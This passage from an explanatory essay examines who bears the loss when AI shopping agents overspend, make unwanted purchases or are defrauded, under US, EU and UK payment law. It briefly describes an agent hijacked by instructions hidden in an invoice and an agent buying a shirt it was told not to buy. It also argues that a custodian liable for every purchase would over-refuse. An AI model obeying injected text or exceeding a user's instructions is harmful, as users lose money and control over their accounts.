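Banks seem to take this view already. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, says banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility if the customer authorised the AI to act. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair. But *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies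 left such agents out of their guidance in 2026, and that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. Financial services lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

A cap can also work and still leave the deployer with a purchase it didn't want. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

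A trustee that used its discretion honestly and carefully probably wouldn't owe anything here either. Regulation Z also lets consumers withhold payment from the card issuer on the same grounds they could use against the seller. They must first try to settle with the seller, and the purchase must generally be over $50 and made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. This right doesn't help the family, because the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. The small firm can't use it for its boxes, because it covers only consumer purchases.

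American Express has promised to cover some of these mistakes. Its terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, require the agent to be registered and to send American Express the customer's authenticated intent, a record of what the customer wanted to buy. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the customer can claim the full price and some related charges after trying to return it where possible. In November 2026, Kiplinger named American Express as the only card provider with such protection.

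Whether American Express would pay for the holiday depends on how much of the request the agent recorded. The flights clearly deviated from the record if it included the dates, but the hotel might not have if it mentioned only a beach holiday. The protection may also do little for users of ChatGPT Wallet, because they approve every cart and American Express could reply that they had approved the wrong weekend. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) describes the wallet as the first product to connect to American Express's system for agents.

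### A fraud on the custodian

Suppose a swindler gets $2,000 out of the firm's account. If the swindler stole a login, the customer is in a fairly strong position. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a third party made it with access obtained through a data breach or a trick. A consumer's liability is then limited, and under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can't impose any liability unless it has made certain disclosures.

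A hijacker who hides instructions in an invoice doesn't need a login, because the agent already has access. For credit cards, Regulation Z's commentary covers someone who obtained a card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. For debit cards, the matching comment in Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the means of access. A credit card customer therefore has a better argument that the payment was unauthorized, though either bank could answer that the agent paid with the customer's authority.

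If the swindler instead sends a fake invoice and the custodian pays it by bank transfer, the firm is in a worse position. State commercial codes generally make a business bear the loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. If that procedure is the custodian's approval, the firm will generally bear the loss when a swindler deceives the custodian into approving a payment.

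A trustee can be liable even when it was deceived. In *Eaves v. Hickson*, an 1861 English case, trustees paid a fund to the wrong people because of a forged marriage certificate. The court made the trustees liable for whatever the recipients and the forger couldn't repay. That is harsh on an honest trustee, but the beneficiaries had even less chance to spot the forgery.

European law similarly distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A record that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented, so the payer has some room to argue that an agent's payment was unauthorised, though having given the agent the credentials would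 weaken that argument.

The UK has similar rules and, since October 2024, has also covered many authorised payments. UK banks must reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities that a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, usually up to £85,000. A British version of the small firm might recover the $2,000 if its owner had believed the invoice. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if the fraudster had tricked an agent or a custodian's program instead. They wouldn't cover a dispute with a genuine supplier about unwanted boxes.

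The table shows who would probably bear each loss under American rules. It assumes that the customer gave the agent access.

| Failure | A trust | The firm's credit card | A consumer's debit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment above the cap | The trustee | The firm | The consumer |
| Unwanted purchase within the cap | The trust, if the trustee was careful | The firm, unless it has cover like American Express's | The consumer |
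| Thief uses a stolen card number or login | The trustee, if it was careless | The bank, except for up to $50 | The bank, above the consumer's limit |
| Hijacked agent pays a swindler | The trustee, if it was careless | Unclear | Unclear, with a weaker case against the bank |

### What a signed mandate proves

A signed mandate helps with the first row because it is good evidence of the limit the owner agreed to. It is much less useful for an unwanted purchase. Wagman points out that a signature can't show that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

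Even the evidence of what a user authorized can be incomplete. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop's records show an order through the user's account, the provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three records can be accurate and still not link the charge to the task.

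This can happen when the user gave the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid access token but cannot see today's instruction, which only the provider has. Luitel proposes linking the records with a task-specific authorisation that identifies the user, the agent and the limits. Other systems would check it before each action, and any later change to the records would be detectable.

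The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require a "custodial user agent", which acts for a user within documented and revocable limits, to keep real-time records. The term refers to the agent itself, not an independent custodian. The bill would also have the government's standards institute work on ways to verify delegated authority. But Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the provider, shop and payment service.

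In the small firm's case, a full chain of records would show whether the owner asked for 100 boxes and the agent ordered 1,000. The records would help less if the owner had written something vague, such as "plenty of boxes".

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who bears such losses, for example by asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made whoever hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

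For the firm, the result of this test depends on the type of failure. The custodian can most easily prevent an overspend, because it only has to compare two numbers. The provider is best placed to stop its model from paying the same bill twice, since one improvement to the model helps every customer. The owner can most easily prevent a mistake caused by a vague instruction.

These are hard to tell apart afterwards, especially when the agent misread an instruction that was also unclear. The chip rule avoided most such arguments because it is easy to check whether a shop's terminal reads chips. A comparable rule for caps could make any payment company liable for the excess if it approved a charge without checking the running total. That would require a shared count like the one EMVCo has proposed.

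Payment companies may not adopt such a rule voluntarily. Wagman expects private standards to be weak on liability, because every company helping to write them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. OpenAI's terms, which leave the loss with the user, are consistent with this.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule would give even a limit written into the agent's prompt some force, since the provider would owe the $2,000 above it. It wouldn't cover losses from an agent that faithfully followed a bad instruction, and providers would presumably raise their prices to pay for the losses it did cover.

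### Making the custodian pay

Strict liability would come closest to a trustee's duty, because the custodian would repay the loss whether or not it was careless. This should be cheap for payments above the cap. If a fault lets an extra $2,000 through a customer's cap once in 500 months, the custodian would pay an average of $4 a month for that customer.

Strict liability for every unwanted purchase would cost far more. If those purchases cost a custodian $150 a month, it would have to raise a $50 monthly fee to at least $200. The owner would also have less reason to write clear instructions.

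Such a custodian would probably also refuse too much. Suppose a $1,200 order has a 2% chance of being a complete waste. Approving it would cost the custodian $24 on average and earn it nothing extra, so it would prefer to refuse even if the firm expected to gain $100. JPMorgan Chase is already blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The bank may have other reasons, such as security, but having to pay for agents' mistakes would give any bank another reason to keep them out.

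This objection is weak for payments above the cap, because the firm wants the custodian to refuse them. A sensible contract would therefore make the custodian strictly liable for those payments, but liable for purchases within the cap only if it was careless.

The custodian must also be able to pay. A human trustee's mistake usually affects one family, but a bug in a shared program can affect every customer on the same day. If a bug costs 1,000 firms $2,000 each, the custodian owes $2 million. If each firm pays $50 a month, the custodian's total income from them is $600,000 a year.

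A bond would cover the gap. If each firm required a $6,250 bond, the old Kansas minimum for a $5,000 account, and a bonding company charged 1% a year, the custodian would pay $62.50 a year per customer, or about $5 a month. The bonding company might charge more because it would have to be ready for 1,000 claims at once.

A custodian shouldn't have to guarantee against unwanted purchases within the cap, but insurance could cover them. Wagman argues that clear rules would help, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. Insurers would also need a record of claims. In April 2026, an American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been "as many press releases" about agents' purchases as transactions. American Express announced that month that it would provide its protection in the future, so its promise didn't rest on a long history of losses.

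A working cap would make insurance easier to price, since one bad month couldn't cost more than $5,000. A firm that could survive such a month may not need insurance. Painter advises consumers to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which costs much less than a policy.
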